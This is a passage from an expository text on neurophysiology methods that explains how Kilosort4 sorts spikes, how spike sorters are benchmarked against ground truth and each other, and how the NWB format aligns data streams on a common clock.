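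At this stage, one neuron may have several templates, and two similar neurons may share one. Neither matters, because the learned templates only have to give every spike something to match. For the same reason, the first pass can miss half the spikes as long as it finds some from every neuron, which is very likely.

### Matching pursuit

Kilosort4 now returns to the voltages and searches for spikes again with the learned templates. It uses matching pursuit, a method from signal processing that finds the best match, subtracts it and repeats. Let *D* be the voltages in a short window, across all the relevant channels and time points, and let *K* be a template at its usual size. The score of the template is the amount by which subtracting it reduces the sum of the squared voltages:

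score = ‖D‖² − ‖D − K‖² = 2(K·D) − K·K.

Here ‖D‖² is the sum of the squared entries of *D*, and K·D is the sum of the products of matching entries of *K* and *D*.

Suppose two neurons fire at once near four electrodes. At a single instant, neuron A's template across the electrodes is (6, 4, 2, 0) and neuron B's is (0, 2, 3, 2). With a little noise, the electrodes record (6, 7, 5, 1). This resembles neither template, so a sorter that grouped spikes by shape alone might attribute it to a third neuron.

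| Stage | Voltages | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 6, 7, 5, 1 | 92 | 45 |
| After subtracting A | 0, 3, 3, 1 | −20 | 17 |
| After subtracting B as well | 0, 1, 0, −1 | −48 | −17 |

A has the higher score, so the program records a spike from A and subtracts its template. B's score then falls from 45 to 17, because A's spike had been adding to the voltages on B's electrodes. B now has the only positive score, so the program records a spike from B and subtracts B's template. Subtracting either template again would make the fit worse, so the search stops, leaving only the noise.

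Unlike the example, Kilosort4 rescales its chosen template to fit each spike before subtracting it. The two patterns in the example overlap so much that subtracting a rescaled A would also remove part of B. Real templates usually overlap much less because each covers about 61 time points on many channels.

Matching pursuit never revises an earlier choice, and in some problems this leads to poor solutions. Pachitariu and colleagues argued in 2016 that it suits spikes, because spikes are rare and most overlaps between them are small when measured across a whole probe. It is also fast. Subtracting a spike changes the data only near that spike, so a graphics processor can subtract many spikes that are far apart in the same round. Kilosort4 runs 50 rounds, and the later ones are quick because few spikes are left.

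The subtraction also gives a cleaner description of each spike. In the example, the program would add only A's template back to the final leftover (0, 1, 0, −1), which gives (6, 5, 2, −1). This keeps the spike's differences from the template but leaves out B. Kilosort4 then discards the templates and sorts these cleaned descriptions from scratch.

### Grouping spikes with a graph

Each spike is now a point in a space where similar spikes lie close together. Kilosort4 links every point to its nearest neighbours and looks for groups with many links inside them. The standard measure of such a grouping is modularity:

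H = (1/2m) × Σ (e − γK²/2m), summed over all clusters.

Here *m* is the number of links in the whole graph. For each cluster, *e* is the number of links inside it, counted from both ends, and *K* is the total number of link ends attached to its points. The term K²/2m is the average value of *e* if the links were random, so a cluster raises the score only if its points have more links to one another than expected. The setting γ controls how finely the data are divided into clusters.

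Well-known programs already maximise modularity, but they cluster spikes poorly because neurons fire at very different rates. One cluster may hold 100,000 spikes and its neighbour fewer than 1,000. A low γ merges the small cluster into another, while a high γ can break the large one into hundreds of pieces.

Kilosort4 instead begins with 200 rough clusters and repeatedly moves each point to the cluster that holds most of its neighbours, with a penalty for large clusters. It stops when the points settle, before the stage where the standard programs start merging clusters. The resulting clusters almost never mix spikes from two neurons, but they often split one neuron's spikes into several groups. Splitting is the better error, because testing whether two clusters belong together is much easier than finding where to divide one.

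### The merging tree and its two tests

To choose which pieces to compare, the program ranks pairs of clusters by how closely they are linked. For clusters *i* and *j*, with *L* links between them and *kᵢ* and *kⱼ* link ends, the value of γ at which merging them starts to pay is

γ = 2mL / (kᵢkⱼ).

This is the actual number of links between the clusters divided by the number expected by chance. Suppose that a graph has 10,000 link ends and two clusters have 2,000 and 1,000 of them. Chance predicts 200 links between the two. If there are 300, the ratio is 1.5, and if there are 20, it is 0.1. Joining the pair with the highest ratio, then the next highest and so on produces a tree, with the small pieces at the bottom and a single cluster at the top. Kilosort4 then works down from the top. At each fork, it applies two tests to determine whether the branches are separate neurons. (It always separates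 them if the ratio is below 0.2.)

One test is based on spike shape. The program finds the direction that best separates the two groups, places every spike along it and draws a histogram. Two distinct groups should produce a bimodal histogram, with two clear peaks and a trough between them. The score is one minus the ratio of the trough's height to the lower peak's height. With peaks of 100 and 40 and a trough of 10, the score is 1 − 10/40, or 0.75.

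A sudden drift may give one neuron two different waveforms, so shape alone can mislead. The other test uses the refractory period, the one to five milliseconds after a spike when a neuron can't fire again. Kilosort4 measures the time from each spike in one group to each spike in the other and plots these differences as a histogram, the cross-correlogram. The histogram has a gap around zero if both groups come from one neuron, but not if they come from two independent neurons, because a spike in one doesn't stop the other from firing. Kilosort4 treats the gap as real if it contains less than a quarter of the expected pairs and if chance would produce such a shortage less than 5% of the time.

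The timing test takes priority, so if the cross-correlogram has a gap, the two groups stay together however different their shapes are. Without a gap, they become separate units only if the shapes are bimodal. People who sort spikes by hand mostly rely on the same two checks. After processing every section, the program compares units across the whole probe and merges similar ones whose cross-correlogram has a gap.

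### What each version kept and replaced

The Kilosort4 paper includes a table of what changed between versions. The main differences are these:

| Version | Treatment of drift | How it learns templates | What becomes a unit | Splits and merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2016) | None | Scaled *k*-means | A template | Mostly by hand |
| 2 (2018) | Templates change gradually over time | Scaled *k*-means | A template | Automatic |
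| 2.5 (2020) | Corrects the voltages | Scaled *k*-means | A template | Automatic |
| 3 (2021) | Corrects the voltages | Recursive pursuit | A cluster of spikes | Automatic |
| 4 (2023) | Corrects the voltages | Graph clustering | A cluster of spikes | Merging tree |

All five versions filter and whiten the data and use matching pursuit. They also run faster partly because of a shortcut from 2016, which approximates each template as the sum of three simple patterns, each with one layout across the electrodes and one time course. Each template then needs three filtering operations instead of one per channel.

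The first version of Kilosort treated each template as one neuron. It found the templates with scaled *k*-means, which groups spikes around a fixed number of average shapes while letting the size of each spike vary. Drift often split a neuron across several templates, and users spent most of their correction time merging them. Version 2 let templates change as the probe moved and began to split and merge them automatically.

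Version 2.5 kept nearly all of this but corrected the voltages for drift before sorting. *Challenges and opportunities for large-scale electrophysiology with Neuropixels probes*, a 2018 review, had already proposed the idea, by analogy with aligning the frames of a microscope film. In the developers' simulations, versions 2 and 2.5 performed about equally well except when the probe jumped suddenly, which version 2 couldn't follow. The makers of Neuropixels 2.0 placed its electrodes closer together and in straight columns, partly to make this correction easier.

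Version 3 added a step that clustered the spikes again after matching pursuit, so its templates no longer had to correspond to neurons. Version 4 used the templates only to find the spikes, and it replaced version 3's clustering method. *How Do Spike Collisions Affect Spike Sorting Performance?* (2022) found that version 3 resolved nearly simultaneous spikes less well than versions 1 and 2, although its developers confirmed that the matching procedure was the same.

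Pachitariu and colleagues switched off parts of version 4 one at a time to measure what each contributes. Removing drift correction, matching pursuit or the cross-correlogram test worsened the results most. Clustering the spikes again after matching helped less, but consistently. Using the cleaned descriptions made only a small difference, although the clusters look much tidier with them. Allowing drift to vary with depth made the least difference. The developers suggest that later steps can fix problems that earlier ones leave.

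Kilosort easily meets the working criterion for accumulation, since each version builds on the code and ideas of the one before. However, Pachitariu led the work throughout, so the sequence mostly shows one group building on its own work. Others also contributed. The IBL maintained a Python port, pyKilosort, when the main program still required MATLAB, and *Kilosort v4.1.3* (Pennington, Pachitariu and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 creators from many institutions.

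### What Kilosort4 owes to shared recordings

The developers relied heavily on other people's data. They demonstrated spike detection and subtraction on a recording that the makers of the first Neuropixels probe had shared, and clustering on one from the IBL. They built hybrid recordings from three more IBL recordings that had very little drift. To check that the program worked with other kinds of electrode, they used two datasets from DANDI, a public archive for neurophysiology data.

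Data for realistic tests of drift were harder to find. To simulate a moving neuron, the Kilosort team needed to know how its spikes look from many positions, and they found that existing computer models of neurons produced unrealistic waveforms. The electrode layout of a Neuropixels 1.0 probe repeats every 40 micrometres, so a neuron that drifts that far is recorded from every position in the pattern. The team searched 512 public IBL recordings and found 11 with continuous drift over at least 40 micrometres.

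For each unit in those 11 recordings, they averaged the spikes at each of 20 depths spaced 2 micrometres apart. They discarded about a quarter of the units because their waveforms changed for reasons other than drift, which left 597. Some of the remaining waveforms changed with depth in ways that interpolation between electrodes could not predict, so the team could not have calculated these changes from recordings in which the probe stayed still.

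This is a strong case of reuse by the working criterion. Only about 2% of the recordings were suitable, and no laboratory would make 500 recordings to obtain 11. The team could have moved a probe on purpose, as Steinmetz and colleagues did, but that would have required new experiments. One drawback was that the IBL had sorted the repository with pyKilosort, so the test waveforms came only from neurons that an earlier Kilosort could find. The developers have also published the simulations, and Kilosort's documentation explains how to rerun the tests.

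### What the user still has to check

A user first gives the program the layout of the probe, and mistakes at this step are easy to see. If the number of channels is wrong, the voltages appear as diagonal streaks. If the channels are in the wrong order, each spike appears on a single channel instead of spreading across neighbouring ones.

The other choices require more judgement. Kilosort's *When to adjust default settings* describes two detection thresholds, one for the generic templates and one for the learned ones. If a neuron seems to vanish and return during the recording, the threshold for learned templates may be too high. Lowering the generic threshold may reveal more units. By default, Kilosort treats the whole probe as drifting by the same amount. If the drift varies with depth, the documentation suggests dividing a single-shank Neuropixels probe into five sections. The documentation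 also recommends turning drift correction off for probes with about 64 channels or fewer, or with contacts 50 micrometres or more apart, because drift estimates for these probes are unlikely to be accurate.

A plot of spikes by depth and time shows whether the drift correction worked. If bands of spikes still move up and down together, drift remains. Some users then try another correction method. *High-Resolution Laminar Identification in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex Using Neuropixels Probes* used Kilosort3 for sorting, but used a general image-alignment routine where the built-in correction was unsatisfactory.

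Kilosort4 labels each unit as "good" or as multi-unit activity, which probably mixes spikes from several cells. The label depends on refractory violations, or pairs of spikes that fall within the refractory period. If 100 such pairs are expected by chance and the unit has 8, its estimated contamination is 8%. Kilosort's README and the Kilosort4 paper both give 20% as the limit for a good unit, but the May 2024 README gave 10%, so it helps to state the limit when reporting a number of good units. Users can also replace the labels with their own.

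A unit labeled "good" may still be incomplete, because a unit with only half of a cell's spikes can have no refractory-period violations. Users look for such cases in Phy, a separate program for inspecting and correcting the output by hand. A unit whose spikes shrink steadily and then disappear has probably drifted out of range, and two similar units with a gap in their cross-correlogram are probably one neuron. Pachitariu and colleagues expect Kilosort4 to need much less manual correction than earlier versions, but they still advise users to check. Kilosort's official guide to these checks, *Using Phy to assess and improve sorting results*, is an unfinished page that refers readers with questions to the developers.

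Updates to Kilosort can also change the results. *Kilosort v4.1.0*, released in July 2025 on the developers' GitHub account, MouseLand, changed how many spikes the clustering step uses. This cut sorting time by 65% for two recordings of about 13 hours, and the published tests showed no loss of accuracy. Users then reported memory problems, and some datasets had neurons split into too many units. The published tests had not revealed either problem. According to MouseLand's *Releases*, version 4.1.3 restored the old default that December.

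Some errors are nearly invisible in any single recording. Users at the IBL reported on GitHub, in *Spike holes*, that Kilosort was missing spikes at the edges of its batches, for about 7 milliseconds in every 2.18 seconds. The pattern became obvious when they plotted more than 600 recordings together, and they also found it in the Allen Institute's data and an earlier public dataset. The first fix shifted the spike times, which made the waveforms look like noise, and a later release corrected that. Kilosort4 does not have the bug.

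The Allen Institute has not re-sorted its Visual Coding recordings. In *Kilosort2 Bug Fix*, an exchange on its user forum, the institute replied that the bug removes at most 0.3% of spikes and is unlikely to affect scientific conclusions. This is probably right for average firing rates, but less certain for studies of rhythms in spike timing, because the gaps recur at a fixed interval.

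## Testing spike sorters when the right answer is unknown

Users noticed the spikes missing from the edges of Kilosort's batches because the gaps came at regular intervals. Most sorting errors leave no such pattern, and the true spikes in a recording from a living brain are unknown. The easiest check is to run a second sorter and compare the results.

### Six sorters on one recording

Buccino, Hurwitz and colleagues (2020), in *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting*, ran six sorters with default settings on 15 minutes of a Neuropixels recording from the Allen Institute. Unit counts ranged from 187 for Tridesclous to 628 for SpyKING Circus, with 446 for Kilosort2.

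To compare the units themselves, the team counted two spikes from different sorters as a match if they fell within 0.4 milliseconds of each other. For two units with *n₁* and *n₂* spikes, the agreement score is

agreement = matches / (n₁ + n₂ − matches),

which is 1 for identical units and 0 for units with no spikes in common. The team treated two units as the same neuron if they scored at least 0.5.

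By this standard, all six sorters agreed on 33 units, and at least two agreed on 263. For four of the six sorters, more than half of the units matched no unit from any other sorter, which comes to at least 800 units. The team found similar disagreement in a Neuropixels recording from another laboratory and in a retinal recording.

The paper compares the 33 shared units with a total of 2,031, which exaggerates the disagreement. That total adds up the six outputs, so a neuron that every sorter finds is counted six times. Tridesclous found only 187 units, so all six sorters could have agreed on at most 187, though 33 is still a small share of that.

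Some mismatches may come from errors within units. *RT-Sort* (2024), which presents another sorter, suggests that false spikes can make two versions of the same neuron look like different neurons. Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 spikes, and two sorters each find 800 of them and add 200 spikes from elsewhere. If their mistakes are independent, they will share about 640 spikes, and their agreement will be 640 / (1,000 + 1,000 − 640), or 0.47. Both sorters have found most of the neuron's spikes, but the comparison counts them as disagreeing.

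### Whether the unshared units are real

To find out which units were real, the team needed a recording with known correct answers (ground truth), so they simulated ten minutes of Neuropixels data from 250 detailed model neurons and ran the same six sorters on it. Kilosort2 recovered 245 of the neurons accurately, more than any other sorter, but it also produced 147 false positives, which are units that matched no neuron. Removing units with too many refractory violations still left 93 false positives.

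Almost every false positive appeared in only one sorter's output. At most four of each sorter's false positives were also found by any other sorter, while most of the true neurons appeared in at least two outputs. This suggests a simple filter that keeps only the units a second sorter also finds. With Kilosort2 and IronClust as the pair, the filter identified 96% of the false positives and 95% of the true neurons. Other comparisons of fewer than four sorters could discard many true neurons. Signal strength was a poor substitute for a second sorter, because many of Kilosort2's false positives had large, clear waveforms.

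The simulation was easier than the real recording, since all six sorters agreed on 139 units in it. The team also asked two experts to inspect Kilosort2's output for the real recording. Both rejected 174 of the units. Of the Kilosort2 units that another sorter had also found, 85% matched one expert's final list and 90% matched the other's. For units that only Kilosort2 found, the figures were 19% and 24%. The experts are an imperfect standard, because they agreed on only 226 of the 351 units that at least one of them accepted, and they could hardly add neurons that Kilosort2 had missed.

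Kilosort's developers, Pachitariu and colleagues, attribute its apparent false positives to the unrealistic waveforms in such simulations. That may explain many of the 147 false units in the simulation, but not the 174 units that both experts rejected in real data. Most unshared units are therefore probably not well-isolated neurons, but a user who discards them all will lose some real ones.

Researchers can also discard many doubtful units without a second sorter. *Comparative analysis of spike-sorters in large-scale brainstem recordings* (2024) ran five sorters and obtained 1,241 units. Removing those with weak signals, many refractory violations or fewer than 500 spikes left 671.

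### Scoring one neuron

When the true spikes are known, a test finds the unit that best matches each true neuron and sorts the spikes into true positives (TP, correctly found), false negatives (FN, missed) and false positives (FP, wrongly included). The standard measures are:

- *Precision* = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the unit's spikes that are correct.
- *Recall* = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the neuron's spikes that the sorter found.
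- *Accuracy* = TP / (TP + FN + FP), which penalises both kinds of error.

Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 spikes and its matching unit contains 950, of which 900 are correct. The sorter has missed 100 spikes and included 50 false ones. Its precision is 900/950, or 0.95, its recall is 900/1,000, or 0.90, and its accuracy is 900/1,050, or 0.86. Accuracy is calculated the same way as the agreement score, with the true neuron's spikes in place of the second sorter's.

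Which measure matters most depends on the study. Precision is especially important when testing whether two neighbouring neurons fire together, because spikes that the sorter assigns to the wrong neuron can create a false correlation. Low recall is a greater problem when measuring how often a neuron fires.

Papers use different measures, sometimes under the same name. Pachitariu and colleagues subtract the rates of false positives and false negatives from 1, which gives about 0.85 in the example. *KIASORT*'s accuracy formula also counts as correct every spike of another neuron that the sorter left out. With 100,000 such spikes in the recording, the example unit would score above 0.99.

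The threshold for a good unit also varies. SpikeInterface, the software Buccino, Hurwitz and colleagues introduced with their comparison, counts a neuron as well detected if its accuracy is at least about 0.8. *KIASORT* requires an F1 score above 0.75, where F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An F1 of 0.75 corresponds to a standard accuracy of only 0.6, so the two counts of good units are not comparable.

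### Four sources of ground truth

The most direct ground truth comes from paired recordings, in which an experimenter attaches a pipette to a neuron beside the probe to record its spikes independently. These experiments are very difficult, and Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues count only a few datasets, with a few dozen neurons at most. One of them, by André Marques-Smith and colleagues, supplied the second Neuropixels recording for the six-sorter comparison, according to SpikeInterface's *Ensemble sorting of a Neuropixels recording 2*. A few dozen neurons can reveal a bad failure but can't show how a sorter performs across brain areas, probes and amounts of drift.

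Biophysical simulations can provide any number of neurons. The 250 model neurons above came from one such program, MEArec. These simulations calculate each neuron's electric field from its branching shape and the currents across its membrane. Because every spike is known, a tester can count false units as well as missed neurons. However, the waveforms look unrealistic, possibly because nearly all the available cell models come from experiments on tissue outside the body, where neurons behave differently. The calculations are also slow.

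Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues use a much simpler simulation in *Opening the black box* (2026). They build each neuron's waveform from a few exponential curves, weaken it with distance from the electrode and add random noise. This takes almost no time, so a developer can test many variations of a method. But the simulation leaves out much of what makes real recordings hard to sort, such as slow voltage fluctuations in brain tissue and the many faint spikes from distant neurons, so a sorter that does well on it may still fail on real data.

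A hybrid recording is a real recording to which someone has added spikes at known times. The noise, drift and surrounding neurons are real, but the tester knows only the added spikes. If the sorter reports a unit that matches none of them, that unit may be an error or one of the recording's own neurons, so hybrid tests can't measure how many false units a sorter produces. The added waveforms also usually come from units that some sorter has already found. A hybrid test therefore reveals little about neurons that every current sorter misses.

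### SpikeForest and the upkeep of sorting software

*HTsort*, a 2021 paper on another sorter, observed that developers usually validate their algorithms under their own conditions, which may introduce bias. It recommended SpikeForest, a public benchmark it described as continuously updating. Magland, Jun and colleagues (2020), in *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters*, had gathered a large collection of recordings with ground truth, run ten sorters on them and published the scores on a website, so anyone choosing a sorter could compare them on the same data.

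By 2026, Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues were calling SpikeForest outdated because nobody had added the more recent sorters. A benchmark like this needs constant work, since every new sorter, and ideally every new version, has to run on the whole collection. Some of the people who could have done that work had moved on to other projects. Alessio Buccino and Samuel Garcia, who co-wrote the SpikeForest paper, went on to lead the two newer testing projects described below.

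The sorters have the same problem. Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues list several that are no longer maintained: Klusta, JRClust and its successor IronClust, SpyKING-CIRCUS, HDSort, WaveClus and YASS. Three of the six programs in the 2020 comparison are on this list. Maintenance usually falls to the original developers, but academia rewards them for starting new projects. The software that sorters depend on also keeps changing. Each version of the programming language Python has official support for five years, and older versions of MATLAB don't work with newer graphics processors, which affects every Kilosort before version 4.

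SpikeInterface, a Python package, reduces this burden by letting people share it. It reads recordings in more than 30 formats and runs at least ten sorters through the same few commands. It also provides each sorter in a container, a package that includes the exact software the sorter needs, so people can still run old versions. However, nobody will fix bugs that turn up later in these preserved programs.

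SpikeInterface now has more than a hundred outside contributors, and the Allen Institute has given up its own sorting code in favour of it, according to a notice reproduced by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms. In 2020, a reviewer of *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting* wrongly expected that the package would "ultimately not find much use", mainly because Phy already did most of what it offered. Both of the newer testing projects build on SpikeInterface and would have been hard to create without it. By the working criterion, this is clear evidence of accumulation, although many of the same people are involved throughout.

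### Kilosort4 against Kilosort2.5

The Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics sorts recordings from many projects and needed to decide whether to switch to Kilosort4. Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues there built a system that adds spikes to an institute's own recordings, runs two or more sorting methods on the result and scores each method.

They used two types of probe and treated each of the four prongs of a Neuropixels 2.0 probe as a separate recording. To avoid changing the data too much, they added only ten artificial neurons at a time, and repeated this five times per recording, with different neurons each time. The artificial neurons fired at random, 15 times a second on average, and their waveforms came from libraries of real waveforms. The software moved the added spikes to follow each recording's estimated drift.

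| | Neuropixels 1.0 | Neuropixels 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 36 | 60 |
| Added neurons | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| Effect size for accuracy | 0.276 | 0.408 |
| Effect size for precision | 0.272 | 0.232 |
| Effect size for recall | 0.319 | 0.415 |

An effect size describes how far apart two sets of scores are, and all six are in Kilosort4's favour. Of the 4,800 added neurons, Kilosort4 found 3,652 with an accuracy of at least 0.2, and Kilosort2.5 found 3,046. Kilosort4's advantage was largest for neurons with weak signals.

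For neurons that both sorters found, Kilosort4 had higher recall but slightly lower precision, meaning it recovered more of each neuron's spikes but also let in a few more false ones. Its overall precision was still higher, presumably because a neuron that a sorter misses scores zero. Kilosort4 also took almost twice as long to run.

The institute made Kilosort4 its default in November 2024, but several projects stayed with Kilosort2.5 for consistency. By August 2025 the pipeline had sorted 789 sessions with Kilosort2.5 and 468 with Kilosort4. Anyone who combines these sessions will need to know which version sorted each one, because they could otherwise mistake an effect of the software for a real difference between brains.

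The team used the same system to test lossy compression, which discards some detail to shrink files and so cuts the cost of storing raw recordings for years. Compressing the voltages about sevenfold, twice as much as lossless compression allows, had no significant effect on sorting for Neuropixels 1.0 and a small effect for 2.0. Kilosort4 did better on the most compressed data than Kilosort2.5 did on the originals.

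Tests this large require so much computing that few groups run them. Comparing the two Kilosorts took 14 hours for one type of probe and 12 for the other, with many machines working in parallel. On a single workstation, each comparison would have taken about five weeks.

The same approach helps with routine sorting. Processing a two-hour session from six Neuropixels 1.0 probes in the cloud took 18.4 hours, cost $66.65 and yielded 4,563 units. Running every step in sequence on one cloud machine with a graphics processor would have taken about 75 hours and cost more than $90. The pipeline is cheaper because it rents machines with graphics processors only for the sorting and uses ordinary ones for the other steps. A laboratory that records with one or two probes would see little gain in speed.

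The team acknowledges that its artificial neurons were not fully realistic. They fired at random, unlike real neurons, and their waveforms didn't necessarily come from the brain area in the recording. These flaws probably affect both versions of Kilosort similarly, so they cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the ranking.

### Sorters in interchangeable parts

A score for a whole sorter doesn't show which step caused the errors. Most modern sorters follow the same broad steps as Kilosort. Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues rewrote several sorters' versions of these steps as interchangeable components in SpikeInterface. They could then give each component perfect input and measure the errors it made by itself.

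Their main tests used simulated half-hour recordings of 500 neurons. In one test, on a recording with no drift, the clustering methods received the exact time of every spike, but the best of them still recovered only about 420 neurons. It mostly missed neurons with weak signals, and firing rate mattered less. In another test, the matching methods received the correct templates. They performed similarly overall, though Wobble, from the abandoned sorter YASS, was best at separating overlapping spikes.

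Drift hurt performance far more than the choice of method did. The team simulated the same neurons with the probe moving, estimated the movement with a program called DREDge, and corrected the voltages by interpolating between electrodes. Every clustering and matching method still did much worse than it had without drift, whereas a perfect correction would have removed the difference.

Interpolation caused the loss by blurring the spikes. Errors in estimating the movement were not the cause, because the loss remained even when the software was given the true movement. The team tried leaving the voltages alone and shifting the templates to follow the drift, but this worked no better. They then supplied the exact waveform of each neuron at every position, which is impossible with a real brain. Matching improved but was still worse than without drift.

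They advise experimenters to keep the probe as still as possible, and to turn drift correction off if the estimated movement is below 10 micrometres. Kilosort's documentation gives 5 to 20 micrometres as the usual range, so the advice to turn correction off would apply to many ordinary recordings. This is compatible with the finding that Kilosort4 performed worse without drift correction, because the Kilosort tests included much larger movements, for which a blurred correction is better than none.

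The team combined the best component for each step into a new sorter, Lupin. It detects spikes with a method from Kilosort, clusters them with one from MountainSort and matches templates with Wobble, which came from YASS. Lupin runs on ordinary processors. In the simulations, it found more neurons than Kilosort4, both with and without drift, and produced fewer false positives. The matching method from YASS is therefore still in use although YASS is not, which would have been less likely if people had to install YASS to use it.

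The journal eLife reviewed the first version of *Opening the black box* and judged the evidence incomplete. The reviewers liked the framework but objected that the claims for Lupin rested on one simplified simulation with one probe layout. One warned of overfitting, because a sorter built from the steps that won on a particular benchmark will naturally do well on that benchmark. Another called the simulator an "ad hoc procedure" and said that its quietest neurons would fire only about 60 spikes in the ten minutes simulated in that version. A third thought a simulation could still be useful without matching real data perfectly, provided that users checked how closely it resembled their own recordings.

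The revised version, from June 2026, has longer simulations, four more probe layouts and three real recordings. It also makes a more modest claim, that Lupin is "competitive with Kilosort4". The added layouts were all tested with the same simulator, so they don't fully answer the objection. The real recordings have no ground truth, so the team judged the units with automatic quality-control programs. By that measure, Lupin and Kilosort4 found similar numbers of good units on average, and Lupin produced fewer that looked like noise. Two of these programs had been tuned on Kilosort4's output, which may have favored Kilosort4.

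### Home advantage

The teams behind Kilosort4, Lupin and KIASORT each built a new test for their sorter, and each sorter came first on its own test.

| Sorter | Test by its own developers | Result on that test | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilosort4 | Hybrid recordings, and simulated drift based on real waveforms | Found 80–90% of neurons with drift, against about 50% for IronClust, the best sorter from another team | Beat Kilosort2.5 at the Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics, but came behind Lupin and KIASORT on their developers' tests |
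| Lupin | Simple simulations, with and without drift | Ahead of Kilosort4 | Similar to Kilosort4 on three real recordings |
| KIASORT | Simulations in which neighbouring neurons drift differently | 5–15% more high-quality units than Kilosort4 when such drift was pronounced | Slightly behind Kilosort4 on the Kilosort team's public tests, but ahead of the other sorters |

This pattern can arise without dishonesty, because developers design a sorter around the problem they consider most important, then build a test that contains that problem. The KIASORT team believes that neurons close together can drift in different ways, so KIASORT tracks each neuron separately. In the team's simulation, a drifting neuron could sit beside a stationary one, which violates Kilosort4's assumption that neurons at the same depth move together. When the simulated neurons all drifted together, the two sorters performed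 about equally well. The choice between them therefore depends partly on how often neighbouring neurons drift differently in real recordings, which can't be learned from a simulation.

The teams took some care to be fair. Pachitariu and colleagues ran the rival programs through SpikeInterface and adjusted some settings to improve their results, while the KIASORT team tuned Kilosort4's detection threshold. They also published less flattering results. The KIASORT paper, for example, reports that KIASORT came second on the Kilosort team's tests, and notes that the gap nearly closes if a good unit is defined by an F1 of 0.75 instead of the Kilosort team's stricter score.

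The Allen comparison is probably the best evidence that Kilosort4 improves on its predecessor. The people who ran it did not develop Kilosort, and one of them, Buccino, helped to develop Lupin, so they had little reason to favour either version. But they compared only these two versions, so their result does not show whether Kilosort4 is better than Lupin or KIASORT.

### Shared drift correction in hybrid tests

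Hybrid recordings can give a less obvious advantage to a sorter that estimates drift the same way the tester does. If the original recording drifts, the added spikes have to drift with it, so the tester must estimate how the brain moved relative to the probe. Suppose the brain shifted by 15 micrometres but the tester's estimate is 10. The added spikes will then move by 10. A sorter that uses the same estimation method will also correct by 10, which is right for the added spikes but wrong for the recording's own neurons. A better sorter that detects the full 15 will overcorrect the added spikes by 5 and get a lower score.

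Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues point out this circularity and recommend that every sorter in a hybrid test use the same drift correction, perhaps as a separate step before sorting. This removes the advantage, but the test then can't show which sorter corrects drift best. The Kilosort team avoided the problem because its hybrid recordings barely drifted and its drift simulations used waveforms from real drifting neurons. The problem matters less in the Allen comparison, because the added spikes followed DREDge's estimate of the drift while both versions of Kilosort applied their own, closely related corrections.

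A fair comparison of sorters from different teams would need more than a common drift correction. The eLife reviewers asked for several kinds of simulation, at least one biophysically detailed, as well as different probe layouts and real recordings checked by experts. They also wanted repeated runs and proper statistics, because a small lead in one simulated recording may be due to chance. Each sorter should get the same amount of tuning, and the results should cover more than one threshold for counting a unit as good. Hiding the test data from the developers beforehand would also help.

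Nobody runs such a comparison for the whole field. A laboratory can at least test the sorters it is considering on its own data, since the Allen system is public and accepts recordings from most kinds of probe. The results will apply to that laboratory's brain areas and noise levels, which a general ranking may not reflect. The Allen pipeline includes only Kilosort2.5, Kilosort4 and a new version of SpyKING-CIRCUS, and adding another sorter takes some programming.

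## Packaging and archiving data in a common format

To learn much from a sorter's list of spike times, a researcher has to know what the animal was seeing and doing at those times, and this information usually comes from other machines.

### One mouse and four clocks

Suppose a mouse runs on a wheel while striped gratings appear on a screen. A Neuropixels probe samples the voltage in the mouse's brain 30,000 times a second. A camera films the mouse's face at 60 frames a second, a computer draws the gratings, and a sensor records the wheel's position whenever the wheel turns. The four devices start at different moments, and each has its own clock.

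The different starting times are easy to correct, but the clocks also run at slightly different speeds. Say the camera's first frame comes 12.4 seconds after the probe starts recording, and the camera's clock is slow by 20 parts in a million. When that clock has counted an hour, 3,600.072 seconds have passed on the probe's clock. Laboratories can solve this by sending the same electrical pulses to every device. If two pulses arrive at times *s₁* and *s₂* on the camera's clock and *t₁* and *t₂* on the probe's, any camera time *s* converts to

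t = t₁ + (s − s₁) × (t₂ − t₁) / (s₂ − s₁).

A pulse at the first frame and another an hour later give the camera's start time and clock rate, so a frame at 1,800 seconds on the camera's clock belongs at 12.4 + 1,800 × 1.00002, or 1,812.436 seconds. Correcting only for the late start would put that frame 36 milliseconds too early and the last frame 72 milliseconds.

Errors of this size can change a conclusion. For example, Delaney and O'Donnell found weaker fast correlations between brain regions in data from eight separate probes. If the probes' clocks had disagreed by 72 milliseconds, most fast correlations between probes would have disappeared from the data, even if they existed in the brain. The finding therefore depends on the original group having aligned the probes correctly.

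A stranger who receives a voltage file, a video and a MATLAB file of stimulus settings does not know how the experimenters aligned them.

### What an NWB file holds

NWB's answer is to put a whole session into one file, or a few linked files, with every stream on the same clock. Rübel, Tritt and colleagues (2022), in *The Neurodata Without Borders ecosystem for neurophysiological data science*, describe the format and the software around it. For the mouse above, a file might look like this:

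| Part of the session | What the file holds | How it gives the time |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | The samples, their unit of measurement and a link to a table of electrodes | A start time and a sampling rate |
| Spikes | A table with one row for each sorted unit | A time for every spike |
| Video | The frames, or a pointer to a separate video file | A time for every frame |
| Gratings | The direction and other settings of each grating | A start and end for each presentation |
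| Running | The speed of the wheel | A time for every measurement |
| Description | The animal's species, age and sex, and the purpose of the session | The date and time at which the common clock starts |

A start time and a rate are enough for the probe, which never skips a sample. Cameras sometimes drop frames, so listing the time of each frame is safer.

Once the data streams share a clock, general-purpose software can display them side by side. Rübel and colleagues show a dashboard for an Allen Institute experiment that recorded the same cell with both a microscope and an electrode. It plots the cell's fluorescence, voltage and spikes together and marks the time of the current video frame.

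NWB doesn't do the alignment, though. The laboratory has to send the pulses and convert the times before it writes the file. If it matches the wrong pulses, the file will still be valid, but the mouse's responses can be recorded as happening before the gratings that caused them.

### Why the first version failed

A consortium of research organisations founded NWB in 2014, and a pilot project produced a draft standard by the following year. Rübel and colleagues write that this version covered too few kinds of experiment and had no reliable software for reading and writing files, which made it hard to use. (They designed its replacement, so they are hardly neutral.)

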